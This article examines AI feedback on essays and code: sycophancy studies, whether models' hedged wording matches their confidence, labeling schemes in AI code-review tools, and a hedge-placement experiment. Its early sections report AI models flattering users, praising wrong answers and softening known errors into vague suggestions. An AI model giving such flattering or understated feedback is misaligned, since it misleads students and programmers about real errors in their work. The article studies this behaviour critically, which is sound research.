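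With assistants making such changes, students who received the AI-assisted feedback scored about five percentage points higher on their revised essays than those who received feedback from assistants alone, although they did no better on a later test. So questions can work as feedback, at least when a person makes sure that the student can tell something is missing.

### Flattery in feedback

FeedbackWriter's designers made it indirect on purpose. A model may also soften feedback to please the user. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) asked AI assistants to comment on arguments, poems and solutions to math problems. The assistants, which are now obsolete, were more positive when users said they liked the text or had written it, and more negative when users said they disliked it.

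Later studies found flattery in feedback on weak answers too. In *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (2025), a model commenting on statistics exams sometimes praised students whose answers were wrong. In one comment it wrote "Good work", then reminded the student that a complete answer must cover every part of the question. It didn't point out that this answer was incomplete, so the student could mistake the reminder for general advice.

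How often models praise excessively depends on the subject. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) reports excessive praise in 41.9 percent of Claude Sonnet 4.6's responses on moral reasoning, but in only 1.3 percent on economics and 0.3 percent on chemistry. GPT-5.4 reached 53.9 percent on moral reasoning. Most of this praise was for the user's answer rather than their character or effort. If the pattern holds for feedback in general, an essay's argument will get more undeserved praise than the dates it cites.

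But praise alone doesn't show that a model understated an error, because a review can praise an essay and still state its errors plainly. None of these three studies measured how often a model detected an error but presented it to the author as optional.

### What developers ask of their models

Developers have published rules against flattery. OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, tells the assistant to give constructive feedback and be a firm sounding board instead of handing out praise. It also says that the facts in an answer shouldn't depend on how the user phrases the question. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models asks Claude to give honest opinions even if they are unwelcome. It lets Claude choose what to emphasize and word it with compassion, but says Claude shouldn't mislead people and should generally avoid being deliberately vague.

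By either set of rules, a model that knows the treaty's date shouldn't just tell the student to "revisit" it. Errors that a model leaves out are harder to judge. A reviewer may skip a misplaced comma to concentrate on a failed argument, and most writers would be grateful, but one who skips the wrong year to keep the student cheerful is misleading the student. The rules are also evidence only of what the developers want, not of what the models do.

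### Is training on approval to blame?

Developers usually train models partly on comparisons, in which a person or another model picks the better of two answers. If the judges favor agreeable answers, the model learns to give them. Sharma and his coauthors found that people, and models trained to predict people's choices, sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one. In 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the model had become too flattering, and said that a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed.

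Parikh (2026), in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, tested the effect of training more directly. He asked 106 models yes-or-no questions about personal decisions, such as what to name a cat. Saying "I've settled on Luna" before asking whether Luna was the better choice raised agreement by 24 percentage points on average. He could compare saved versions of four models from before and after the later stages of training, and the effect grew in all of them. In OLMo 3.1 32B, it rose from 19 to 42 points at the stage where the model learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

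But Parikh's questions have no wrong answers, so a model that agreed about the cat wasn't hiding an error. The results also don't show that users' approval was the cause, since developers can choose the preferred answers in other ways. Models may have learned some of their softness from human reviewers, whose tactful comments are part of the training data.

Failure to detect errors, rather than a tendency to please, probably explains most of the errors that the two models in Alharbi's audit didn't report. The verification instruction made it clear that the user wanted errors reported, and the models still missed 78 percent of them. They also gave rejected papers scores of about 7 out of 10, compared with 3.4 from human reviewers. A tendency to please could explain those scores, but a reviewer that can't detect a paper's faults will also score it highly.

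If a model rejects a statement when asked directly but calls it "an oversimplification" when the user needs something else, failure to detect the error can't explain the softer wording. Plausible causes include training on approval, imitation of human tact and the nature of the request. Running the planted-error test on saved versions of a model from each stage of training would help separate these causes. If the model still called 1918 false when asked neutrally but began telling authors to "revisit the date" after training on preferred answers, that stage would be the likely cause.

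## Does an AI's wording match its confidence in a criticism?

If a model says a student's date of 1918 is false when asked neutrally, but tells the student to "revisit the date", it sounds less certain than it is. So far, researchers have measured such mismatches mostly in answers to factual questions. They compare a model's wording either with the truth or with the model's own confidence, and the two comparisons can give different results for the same remark.

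### Comparing confidence with the truth

A reviewer is calibrated against the truth if its criticisms are right as often as its confidence implies. Of the criticisms it holds with 80 percent confidence, 80 percent should be correct. Researchers usually measure the mismatch with the expected calibration error. They group statements by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and the share correct in each group, and average the gaps, weighted by group size. Suppose a reviewer makes ten criticisms with 90 percent confidence, of which six are correct, and ten with 50 percent confidence, of which five are correct. The gaps are 0.3 and 0, so the error is 0.15.

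Tao, Yeh and colleagues applied this measure to wording in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025). They trained a small model on human ratings to convert hedged sentences into confidence scores. GPT-5 mini correctly answered only about 20 percent of the questions in SimpleQA, a hard factual test, and its wording had an error of 0.48. When the researchers told it to hedge if it was uncertain, the error fell to 0.34. On an easier test, where it answered nearly 60 percent correctly, the error fell from 0.25 to 0.21.

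Even a well-calibrated AI can still leave readers unable to tell its valid criticisms from its mistaken ones. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, describe a model that gives every answer 60 percent confidence and is right 60 percent of the time. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is the same whether an answer is right or wrong. If Stoakes was right that about half of Sashiko's comments on Linux patches were valid, the tool could have become calibrated by adding "there is an even chance that this is wrong" to every comment, but developers would still have had to check them all.

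A model that reports only its high-confidence criticisms will also leave out many correct ones. Yona, Geva and Matias simulated a well-calibrated model whose confidence separated right from wrong answers about as well as published methods do. To cut its error rate from 25 to 5 percent, the model had to withhold 52 percent of its correct answers. A code reviewer with the same limitation would leave out about half of the bugs it had correctly identified. This is a good reason to let reviewers report uncertain criticisms, as long as the wording marks them as uncertain.

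### Comparing wording with the model's own confidence

Faithful calibration means that a model sounds as certain as it is by an internal measure. If a model wrongly concludes every time that the averaging function crashes on short lists, and says so flatly, its wording still matches its confidence. Better wording can't remove errors like this, which Yona, Geva and Matias call "honest mistakes".

Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, proposed a way to measure faithful calibration. For a question about the treaty's date, it works like this:

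1. Ask the model the question and keep its answer, such as "It was probably 1919."
2. Ask the same question 20 more times, with settings that allow the answers to vary.
3. Have a second model, the judge, count the new answers that contradict the original one. If one of the 20 gives 1920, the confidence is 1 − 1/20, or 0.95.
4. Have the judge estimate how probable a reader would think the answer is, going by the wording alone. This is the answer's decisiveness. If the judge gives "probably" a score of 0.70, the gap between decisiveness and confidence is 0.25.

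The confidence score measures consistency, which is only a stand-in for whatever certainty the model has. The decisiveness score is also an estimate. When Tao and colleagues had GPT-5 score hedged sentences with the 2024 method, its scores typically differed from human ratings by about 17 points out of 100. Their own small model was off by about 7 points, but it was trained on ratings from the same survey. A gap of 0.1 between the two scores for a single remark could therefore be measurement error.

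Repeated reviews are harder to compare than repeated answers to a question. Suppose a model says the divisor in the averaging function is wrong, then reviews the function 20 more times. It criticizes the divisor in ten of those reviews and doesn't mention it in the other ten. None of the new reviews contradicts the criticism, so the 2024 formula gives a confidence of 1. *MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) instead asks the judge whether each new response supports the statement. A "no" counts fully against the statement, and "not applicable" counts half as much. The confidence would therefore be 0.5 if the judge answers "no" for the reviews that don't mention the divisor, or 0.75 if it answers "not applicable". A researcher could avoid the problem by repeatedly asking the model a neutral question, such as whether the function returns the right average for short lists.

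"Consider checking the divisor" causes a different problem because it doesn't assert anything. Both methods score assertions and leave out responses that contain none, so they could skip the remarks that understate a defect. Alternatively, the judge might supply an assertion, such as "the divisor may be wrong", and score a claim the reviewer never made.

### A worked example

A review usually contains several criticisms, so the researchers average the gaps:

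faithfulness = 1 − the average of |decisiveness − confidence|

The vertical bars mean only the size of each gap counts, not its direction. A score of 1 means every statement sounds exactly as certain as the model is. Suppose a model makes three criticisms of the student's essay, with the following invented scores.

| Criticism | Confidence | Decisiveness | Decisiveness minus confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
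| "The year 1918 might be wrong." | 0.95 | 0.40 | −0.55 |
| "Your figure for the size of the German delegation is wrong." | 0.60 | 0.90 | +0.30 |
| "It is very likely that you have the wrong place for the armistice." | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |

The sizes of the gaps add up to 0.85, and their average is about 0.28, so the review's faithfulness is about 0.72.

The student can't tell from that number whether a remark is too soft or too strong. The remark about the year is much too soft, so the student may ignore it, while the remark about the delegation is too strong and may lead the student to change a correct figure. A review would get the same score if it had three remarks that were all too soft by 0.28, or all too strong by 0.28.

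Keeping the plus and minus signs wouldn't help, because errors in opposite directions would partly cancel out. The average here would be only −0.08, which looks like a slight tendency to understate. A researcher can measure both errors by adding them up separately. In this review, understatement contributes 0.18 to the average gap and overstatement 0.10.

### The conditional score

Averaging faithfulness over many responses can also give a high score to a model that never hedges. If every answer sounds completely certain, the average faithfulness equals the model's average confidence, so a model with an average confidence of 0.9 would score 0.9 without ever adjusting its wording.

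Yona, Aharoni and Geva therefore introduced conditional mean faithful generation, or cMFG. They sort responses into ten groups by confidence, from 0–0.1 up to 0.9–1, average the faithfulness within each group, and then average the ten results, weighting each group equally. The essay review above has an average confidence of 0.82, so it would go into the 0.8–0.9 group. A model that always sounds certain has a cMFG of about 0.5, because its faithfulness is high in the high-confidence groups and low in the low-confidence ones.

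A model can get a cMFG of 0.75 by making every answer sound like an even chance, although researchers often treat 0.5 as the score of any model whose wording is unrelated to its confidence. Each answer then has a decisiveness of 0.5, so the average gap between decisiveness and confidence across the ten groups is 0.25. A reviewer that expressed the same doubt about the wrong date and a wild guess would therefore score fairly well. To catch this, a researcher also has to check whether decisiveness rises and falls with confidence.

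In May 2026, Yona, Geva and Matias put the typical cMFG of the best current models, a measure of how well their wording matches their confidence, at 0.5 to 0.7. A model that hedged everything would score higher but would be useless to anyone deciding which answers to trust.

*MetaFaith* tested 16 somewhat older models on ten sets of questions covering general knowledge, science, mathematics and other subjects. When not asked to express uncertainty, the models had average cMFG scores of 0.36 to 0.54 and often sounded almost completely certain even when their answers varied widely. With the best of several simple prompts for each set, the range was 0.50 to 0.62. For 14 of the 16 models, average decisiveness and average confidence correlated only weakly across the sets (between −0.22 and 0.23).

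Later studies use a revised score, cMFG\*, which covers only the range of confidence that a model shows. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (Liu, Caciularu and colleagues, 2026) reports 0.61 for GPT-5, 0.66 for Gemini 3 Flash and 0.70 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, all with prompts designed to improve the match between wording and confidence. These results aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones because the formula changed. Newer models have since replaced these three.

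The result also depends on how confidence is measured. Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, tested models that write out their reasoning before answering. They estimated confidence in three ways: by resampling each step, from the probabilities the model gave to possible next words, and from a combination of word probabilities and the model's internal activity. For the same QwQ-32B text, the average cMFG\* was 0.67 by resampling, 0.76 by word probabilities and 0.73 by the combined measure.

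QwQ-32B's results on a set of expert-level questions show how much the verdict on a model's wording can depend on what it is compared with. The average decisiveness of its reasoning was 0.55. Its average confidence was 0.61 when measured by word probabilities, so the wording was about right, but 0.82 by the combined measure, so the wording was much too soft. The model answered only 11 percent of the questions correctly, so it probably sounded far too sure relative to its accuracy. This comparison is rough, because a chain of reasoning can contain many sound steps and still end in a wrong answer.

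### Better prompts

The simplest remedy is to ask the model to express its uncertainty. In *MetaFaith*, such requests raised cMFG by up to 0.2, and their exact wording made little difference. *MetaFaith* also tested five models with 12 more elaborate strategies, including worked examples, step-by-step instructions and assigned personalities. The best of these raised a model's average by up to 0.08, but none worked reliably across models and sets of questions.

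Their own method has one model write instructions for another to reflect on how confident it is and show this in its answer. They report improvements of up to 61 percent, and human judges preferred the resulting answers to those from a simple request 83 percent of the time. Prompts of this kind mostly did not help the reasoning models that Gani and colleagues tested.

Methods that improve calibration against the truth can make faithful calibration worse. *MetaFaith* tested one that asks the model to recall relevant facts and reflect on them before it gives its confidence. When this was combined with a request to hedge, GPT-4o mini's faithful calibration score (cMFG) fell from 0.57 to 0.21 on PopQA, a question set that includes many obscure people and works. A developer who improves calibration against the truth therefore can't assume that the model's wording matches its confidence.

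### Training a model to hedge

*Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (Eikema, Ilia and colleagues, 2025) introduces Faithful Uncertainty Tuning, which trains a model on its own answers with suitable hedges added. For each of 5,654 questions, the researchers sampled ten answers and measured how consistent each one was with the rest. They used this consistency to choose a hedge from a table based on research into how people understand such words. "Possible" stood for a confidence between 0.40 and 0.55, "likely" for 0.55 to 0.70 and "very likely" for 0.80 to 0.90. Another model then worked the hedge into the answer.

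On PopQA, cMFG rose from 0.52 to 0.71 for Tülu 3 8B, from 0.53 to 0.79 for OLMo 2 7B, and from 0.52 to 0.78 for OLMo 2 13B. The 13B model improved almost as much on two other sets of general-knowledge questions. However, its accuracy fell by 0.5 to 3.6 percentage points, depending on the set.

The trained models sometimes give an answer and call it improbable in the same sentence, as in "It is unlikely that Bryan Elsley was the director of Two of Us." This is an odd but informative answer to a trivia question. In a code review, "it is unlikely that the divisor is wrong" would mean that the flaw probably doesn't exist, and the programmer might wonder why the reviewer mentioned it. A tool that hedges criticisms this way would also need a rule for leaving out the least likely ones.

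Liu, Caciularu and colleagues compared this training with other methods on ten sets of questions. Their own method first trains a model to give each sentence a confidence number, rewarding numbers that agree with the model's resampled answers. It gives extra weight to good responses when the model also correctly predicted how well its numbers would match those answers. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, then rewrites the response with hedges that suit the numbers.

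| Method | Llama 3.1 8B: cMFG\* | Llama 3.1 8B: accuracy | Qwen3 8B: cMFG\* | Qwen3 8B: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.60 | 31% | 0.54 | 55% |
| MetaFaith prompt | 0.67 | 28% | 0.63 | 51% |
| Faithful Uncertainty Tuning | 0.66 | 31% | 0.67 | 38% |
| Confidence training and rewriting | 0.82 | 41% | 0.83 | 57% |

Faithful Uncertainty Tuning performed worse here than in the original study, and Qwen3's accuracy fell sharply. Both trained methods used only PopQA for training, so the new method's results on the other nine datasets are a fair test of whether it generalizes to other questions. But the method's inventors ran the comparison, and both models are small. The table doesn't show whether the method would make a large model's code reviews more faithful.

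### Rewriting the hedges afterwards

Developers can also correct a model's wording afterwards, without changing the model itself. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (Yeh, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called RALC that does this in four steps. It estimates how confident the original response would sound to readers, then adjusts that estimate using a record of how often similar confidence was justified. Next, it searches a list of hedging expressions for those closest to the adjusted level. Finally, a language model rewrites the response using these expressions.

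In tests with five open models on three sets of questions, RALC improved calibration by up to 58 percent and "faithfulness" by up to 66 percent. Faithfulness here measures how surprised readers would be to learn whether the answer is correct, so it compares the wording with the truth, not with the model's own confidence. The 66 percent therefore can't be compared with gains in cMFG.

To use RALC on criticisms, a developer would need a collection of past criticisms labeled correct or incorrect. Running the code could supply the labels for claims about what a function returns. A criticism like "the name `x` is clumsy" has no correct label, so the system could not learn from it.

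### One hedge, several meanings

All of these methods assign each hedge a single level of confidence, but readers interpret the same hedge differently. Yeh and colleagues therefore represent each hedge as a spread of values. For example, two phrases might both average 0.7. Nearly all readers might place the first between 0.65 and 0.75, while half take the second to mean 0.5 and half take it to mean 0.9. The two phrases would get the same decisiveness score, but a reviewer who wants readers to understand a criticism in the same way should choose the first.

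It is hard to say how much readers differ in their understanding of hedged expressions. Tao and colleagues collected five ratings for each of 10,000 such expressions, then discarded ratings far from those of workers who had followed the instructions carefully. Only 12,762 of the 50,000 ratings remained. Some of the discarded ratings must have come from careless workers, but others may have come from people who understood the expression differently.

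If a model uses hedges in its own way but consistently, a regular user could learn what its "perhaps" means. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested 13 models for this consistency on 11 sets of questions. For each hedge, they calculated the model's average confidence when it used that hedge on one set, then checked how well this average predicted its confidence on other questions. Depending on the model, the prediction was off by an average of 0.08 to 0.16 on new questions from the same set and 0.12 to 0.29 on questions from other sets.

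The models did distinguish hedged statements from unhedged ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash ranked its expressions in much the same order across sets, with an average correlation of 0.86, but the correlation fell to 0.39 when Liu and Cohan excluded unhedged statements. If reviews follow the same pattern, a programmer may learn something from whether a model hedges at all, but little from whether it says "possibly" or "probably". What the programmer learns from the model's code reviews may also not apply to its comments on an essay.

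### Confidence doesn't identify preferences

A model whose wording perfectly matches its confidence can still present a preference as an error. Suppose a model reviews the averaging function 21 times and calls `x` an incorrect name every time. Measured by resampling, its confidence is 1. If its wording is just as certain, its faithfulness is also 1, yet `x` is a legal name and the programmer has no error to fix.

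If a reviewer presents a preference as an error, adding a hedge wouldn't correct the label. "The name `x` might be incorrect" still presents the choice as a question of fact that the reviewer hasn't settled. "I would call it `readings`, but either name works" makes clear that the choice is a matter of preference, and the reviewer can say it with complete certainty.

Low confidence doesn't show that a criticism is a preference either. A model may give a different year each time because it doesn't know when something happened, and it may suggest a different variable name each time because several would work. Yona, Geva and Matias acknowledge that one number can't separate the reasons for uncertainty, which include an ambiguous request, a lack of knowledge and doubt about how the model ought to behave.

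They also note that later training stages tend to make models favor a narrow range of answers and become more overconfident. A model may therefore recommend the active voice in every sample because training made it favor that advice, not because it has evidence that the passive is a problem.

One could instead ask the model repeatedly whether the name `x` breaks any rule the programmer has accepted. That question has an answer, and the consistency of the replies would measure the model's confidence in the answer it gives. But a model that consistently mistakes a large company's naming rules for the programmer's own would appear confident even though it was wrong.

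Studies of faithful calibration have mostly avoided this difficulty by using questions with known answers. Yona, Aharoni and Geva excluded questions with more than one correct answer, and Yona, Geva and Matias set contested claims aside. Gani and colleagues included legal problems and everyday reasoning puzzles, but these also had answers to check. None of these studies scored a model's comments on someone else's work. *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026) covers a related task, in which a model changes code, but confidence that a revision is correct differs from confidence that a comment describes a defect.

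However, an AI reviewer can restate some preferences as predictions that researchers can test. "The active voice is better here" has no agreed test, but a researcher could test "most readers of this journal would prefer the active voice here" by showing both versions of the sentence to a random sample of readers and counting their choices. After many such predictions, the researcher could check whether about 80 percent of those the model made with 80 percent confidence were right.

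A model's confidence that most readers prefer something is different from the percentage of readers who do. If a large survey found that 55 percent of readers preferred the active voice, a reviewer could be almost certain that most of them did, although nearly half didn't. A student needs to know both the reviewer's confidence and the percentage to decide how much the advice matters.

The same approach works for some expert judgments. For example, a survey could test the prediction that "most historians would call the Treaty of Frankfurt a weak counterexample." The reviewer should often be modest about such predictions. Kim and colleagues' scientists disagreed so often about the significance of a criticism that 95 percent confidence in a prediction of the next scientist's rating would usually be too high.

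## How can feedback show which points are checkable and which are opinion?

A programmer may not know whether "rename `x`" is a correction or a preference, even when the reviewer's wording matches its confidence. The reviewer can make this clear with a label, such as "nit" or "must", or by giving a reason, such as an input that makes the code fail. Several labeling schemes exist, but most mark how serious a problem is or whether a change is required, so the user still has to work out whether a comment points out an error or states a preference.

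### Labels that people write by hand

Google's prefixes "Nit" and "Optional" mostly show how strongly the reviewer wants the programmer to act on a point. A third prefix, "FYI", marks a point that the reviewer doesn't expect the programmer to act on in the current change. A reviewer could use it for a fact ("Python's standard library has a `mean` function") or an opinion ("I find one-letter names hard to search for"), so it doesn't show which of the two a point is.

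*Key words for use in RFCs to Indicate Requirement Levels* (Bradner, 1997) defines the capitalized words that Internet technical standards use to state requirements. MUST marks an absolute requirement. SHOULD allows exceptions for someone who has a valid reason and has weighed the consequences. MAY marks something optional. None of these words indicates how much harm a violation would do, and Bradner advises authors to explain the security consequences separately. He also tells them to use the words sparingly, and not to impose a particular method if systems can work together without it. By that standard, a reviewer couldn't write "you MUST rename `x`", because the function works under either name.

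Many academic journals ask reviewers to divide their points into major and minor comments. These labels indicate how serious a point is, not how certain it is, and authors usually have to respond to both kinds. The wrong year in the treaty essay would probably be a minor comment, although anyone can check it and the student has to correct it. The weak counterexample might be a major comment, although it is a matter of judgment.

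Conventional Comments, a public standard for labeling comments in any kind of review, covers more of the four things. The reviewer starts each comment with a label and can add a tag in parentheses. "Issue" marks a specific problem, "suggestion" a proposed improvement, and "question" a possible problem the reviewer isn't sure about. "Todo" is for small but necessary changes, and "nitpick" is for "trivial preference-based requests". The tags "blocking" and "non-blocking" show whether the author has to resolve the comment before the work can be accepted. A reviewer can write "issue (non-blocking)" to report a real flaw without holding up the work.

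Labels don't help much if the comment is vague. The standard's first example is "This is not worded correctly", which it improves by adding either "suggestion" or "issue (non-blocking)". Both labels fit because the comment doesn't explain what is wrong with the wording. With "suggestion" in front, the comment also presents the wording as incorrect but the correction as only a proposal. A later version is a request to match the wording of the marketing page, which the author can check.

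### Labels in AI code review products

AI code reviewers usually comment on pull requests, which are proposed changes to a shared project. Most of these reviewers label their comments by severity. GitHub's *Copilot code review comment experience improvements* (2026) announced High, Medium and Low labels for Copilot's comments but did not define them. Google's *Customize Gemini Code Assist behavior in GitHub* lists four levels, from LOW to CRITICAL.

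Some severity labels also suggest whether a point is checkable or a matter of opinion. GitHub's *Catch issues before merge* describes another tool, which checks code against a set of rules and labels its findings Error, Warning or Note. "Error" covers both problems likely to cause bugs and "major maintainability risks". Maintainability is largely a matter of judgment, so calling such a risk an "error" overstates how settled it is.

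The labels in Anthropic's *Code Review* combine how serious an issue is with whether the fix can wait. "Important" marks a bug that the programmer should fix before merging, and "Nit" marks a minor issue that is worth fixing but needn't delay the merge. "Pre-existing" marks a bug that was in the project before the change, which is useful to know but doesn't indicate how serious the bug is.

OpenAI's *Build Code Review with the Codex SDK* shows programmers how to use Codex, the company's coding agent, to build a reviewer that rates confidence and importance separately. Each finding gets a confidence score from 0 to 1 and a priority from 0 to 3, and the GitHub version prints both under the comment. However, the sample prompt doesn't explain the priority levels or what the confidence refers to. If the reviewer gave "rename `x`" a confidence of 0.9, the programmer couldn't tell whether the score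 referred to the name breaking a rule or to most people preferring the new one.

Two companies that sell AI code review come closer to marking the kind of claim. Qodo sorts findings into categories that include bugs, violations of the organization's rules and unmet requirements, so the category identifies the standard that the code fails to meet. Qodo's *Code review* also describes separate labels for how strongly a finding calls for action (Action Required, Review Recommended or Informational). CodeRabbit's *Code review overview* describes five severity levels and badges for subject areas, such as "Functional Correctness" and "Maintainability & Code Quality". But the subject of a comment doesn't show whether it is checkable or a matter of opinion. The maintainability badge covers both naming and adherence to best practices, so a name that breaks the team's rules and a name that the reviewer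 merely dislikes could carry the same badge.

| Scheme | Kind | Confidence | Severity | Demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's prefixes | No | Only in the definition of "Optional" | Partly, with "Nit" | Yes |
| Bradner's key words | No | No | No | Yes |
| Major and minor comments | No | No | Yes | By implication |
| Conventional Comments | Partly | "Question" marks doubt | Only for trivial points | Yes |
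| GitHub's Copilot | No | No | Yes | No |
| Google's Gemini Code Assist | No | No | Yes | No |
| Anthropic's Code Review | Partly | No | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI's guide | No | Yes | Mixed into priority | Mixed into priority |
| CodeRabbit | Partly, by subject | No | Yes | Only with "Info" |
| Qodo | Yes, for breaches of a standard | No | Yes | Yes |

Products with similar scales can rate the same flaw differently, such as a one-letter name that a team has banned. Google says violations of a team's style guide typically reach the severity at which Gemini posts a comment. Anthropic's tool treats violations of a project's general instructions as nits unless the team raises them to Important. In OpenAI's *Codex code review in GitHub*, a team can have spelling mistakes in its documentation rated "P1", one of the two highest priorities. The ratings partly reflect what a team cares about, so a programmer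 can't read them as measurements of harm.

### Is a nit small or subjective?

The label "nit" has two meanings in code review. Google uses it for a small change that the programmer technically should make, while Conventional Comments uses "nitpick" for a small change that is a matter of preference. Anthropic's sample nit is that a function called `parseExpiry` "silently returns 0 on malformed input". Anyone can confirm that by giving the function a malformed value, but a programmer who learned the word from Conventional Comments might dismiss the finding as taste.

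Anthropic also offers a sample rule that rates suggestions about style, naming and refactoring (reorganizing code without changing what it does) as "Nit at most". Under that rule, a suggestion to rename `x` would get the same yellow marker as the malformed input.

The size of a problem doesn't determine whether it is checkable or a matter of opinion. A misspelled word and the name `x` are both small problems, but only the misspelling is checkable, while the name is a matter of taste. The wrong divisor is serious and checkable, while the weak counterexample may be serious but takes judgment to assess. With Conventional Comments, a reviewer can label the misspelling "todo" or "typo" and the name "nitpick". A reviewer whose tool offers only "nit" can add a few words, such as "small, but wrong" or "small, and only my taste".

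Other labels have the same problem. CodeRabbit defines its "Trivial" level as low-impact suggestions for improving code quality, so a trivial bug has no obvious place. CodeAnt AI's *Code Review* includes the category "possible bug", which combines the type of problem with uncertainty about whether it exists.

### Giving the grounds

A reviewer can often make the kind of claim clear without any label:

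- A failing input shows that a criticism of code is checkable: "For 4 and 6, with n set to 3, the function returns 3.33."
- A quoted source does the same for a fact: "The treaty gives its date as 28 June 1919."
- A named rule tells the user which standard the reviewer is applying: "Section 2 of your team's style guide bans one-letter names."
- "I would prefer `readings`" openly presents the point as a preference.

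The grounds for an expert judgment are the reviewer's reasons. A reviewer who looks for grounds may also discover that the label was wrong. For example, a reviewer about to call `x` incorrect would look for a failing input or a rule against it, find neither, and see that the criticism is a preference.

Some code review products already show how to check the problems they report. CodeAnt AI includes steps for reproducing a problem. CodeRabbit (2026) provides step-by-step instructions for testing whether a suspected security hole is real, and can also run the steps itself and keep the evidence. Anthropic suggests that teams require a file and line number for any claim about what the code does, so that the reviewer can't guess from a function's name.

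OpenAI has tested whether its reviewer's findings name the relevant rule, location and priority. In its main set of tests, versions of the reviewer that had the project's rules found 98 percent of the violations they were supposed to report, while a version without the rules found 58.3 percent. OpenAI was testing its own product, but the result makes sense because a reviewer is unlikely to enforce a rule it wasn't given.

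Stating the grounds for a criticism doesn't show how serious the problem is or whether it has to be fixed. For example, a function may fail only on an input that never occurs in practice, so the reviewer still has to explain how much the failure matters and whether the programmer has to act.

### The comments rewritten

The table rewrites the four mislabeled comments on the averaging function and the treaty essay.

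| Mislabeled | Rewritten |
|---|---|
| "You might consider handling short lists." | "The divisor is wrong for short lists. I ran the function on 4 and 6 with n set to 3, and it returned 3.33 instead of 5. This affects every list with fewer than n readings, so please fix it before anyone uses the averages." |
| "`x` is an incorrect variable name." | "I'd call the list `readings`, so that people can see what it holds. The function works the same either way, so it's up to you." |
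| "You may want to revisit the date." | "You describe the setting well, but the year should be 1919. The treaty gives its date as 28 June 1919, and 1918 would put the signing before the peace conference began. Please correct it before you hand the essay in." |
| "The passive voice here is an error." | "Your sentence is correct. I'd prefer the active voice, because it tells the reader who signed, but keep the passive if you want to emphasize the treaty." |

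In the comment on the divisor, the programmer can check the claim by running the failing input, and "I ran the function" shows why the reviewer is confident. The range of affected lists shows how serious the error is, and "please fix it" makes the demand. In the comment on the name, "I'd call" marks a preference, "works the same either way" shows that keeping the current name does no harm, and "it's up to you" leaves the choice to the programmer.

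A reviewer who had read only the function could hedge the diagnosis, but should still explain that the bug, if real, needs fixing before anyone uses the averages.

The historian's remark needs different wording because it is a judgment that historians could dispute, rather than a correction or a matter of taste: "I think the Treaty of Frankfurt is a weak counterexample, because France and Germany were at war again in 1914. Another historian might give more weight to the 43 years of peace. Your argument depends on this example, though, so I'd advise adding a second one."

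Plans can contain checkable errors too. Suppose a plan for a bilingual website schedules the final English text for 20 March, three weeks of translation into Spanish after that, and the launch of both versions for 3 April. A reviewer who knew these dates conflict might still write, "You may want to allow a little more time for translation." A clearer comment would be, "The launch date is a week too early. Three weeks from 20 March is 10 April, so the Spanish pages would be unfinished on 3 April. Please move the launch or shorten the translation before you announce a date." The author can check the claim by counting the days, and can still choose how to solve the problem.

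### An experiment with hedges

The rewritten comments hedge the points that are in doubt. *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) tested how much the placement of hedges matters, using a puzzle rather than criticism of anyone's work. A person who could see the target pattern told an AI which piece to place, and the AI chose from 24 similar pieces that the person couldn't see. The researchers showed recordings of these exchanges to 210 adults in the United Kingdom, who judged whether the AI had chosen the right piece and whether they would accept its move.

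Each participant saw one of five versions with the same placements. Only the AI's message or the participant's view of the board differed.

| What participants saw | Accepted correct placements | Accepted wrong placements |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's original message | 79% | 78% |
| The message and a precise description of the piece | 79% | 57% |
| The same, with hedges on about half of the wrong placements | 74% | 36% |
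| The same, with hedges wherever the AI was uncertain | 60% | 50% |
| The original message and the board | 65% | 30% |

With only the original message, participants accepted wrong placements about as often as correct ones. The description alone cut acceptance of wrong placements by 21 percentage points and barely affected acceptance of correct ones, although participants thought the AI sounded just as confident. They could compare the description with the instruction and notice a mismatch. This is some evidence for giving grounds, because a description of the piece lets people check a move much as a failing input lets them check a criticism.

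In the third version, the researchers knew which placements were wrong and hedged only those. Acceptance of the wrong placements fell from 59 percent with the description alone to 34 percent with the hedges. Acceptance of correct placements fell from 79 to 74 percent, a difference that could be due to chance.

No real system could place hedges this way, because that would require knowing which placements were wrong. In the fourth version, Poelitz and colleagues therefore added a hedge whenever the AI's stated probabilities were spread widely over the possible pieces. Of these hedges, 69 percent were on wrong placements, but about 64 percent of all placements in the study were wrong, so random hedges would have fallen on wrong placements almost as often.

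The AI's misplaced hedges may have done harm. Acceptance of correct placements that carried a hedge fell from 87 to 49 percent, while acceptance of wrong ones without a hedge rose from 56 to 62 percent. The drop comes from only 13 placements, and the researchers describe it without testing it statistically. Acceptance of wrong placements that carried a hedge also fell, from 57 to 41 percent, but this could have been chance.

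The recorded placements came from GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, but newer models also had trouble hedging in the right places. If GPT-5.5 had hedged whenever its uncertainty was above its median in the version of the task with images, it would have hedged 68 percent of its wrong placements, but also 41 percent of its correct ones.

Hedging a correct placement is like understating a defect, since both cast doubt on something true. If people respond to criticism as the participants responded to placements, poorly placed hedges could make them reject valid corrections. But the participants had no work of their own to defend, and their answers didn't affect the puzzle. A student may resist criticism more than the participants resisted a placement, or may act on a hedged comment anyway because the teacher gives the grade.

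### Do labels change what people fix?

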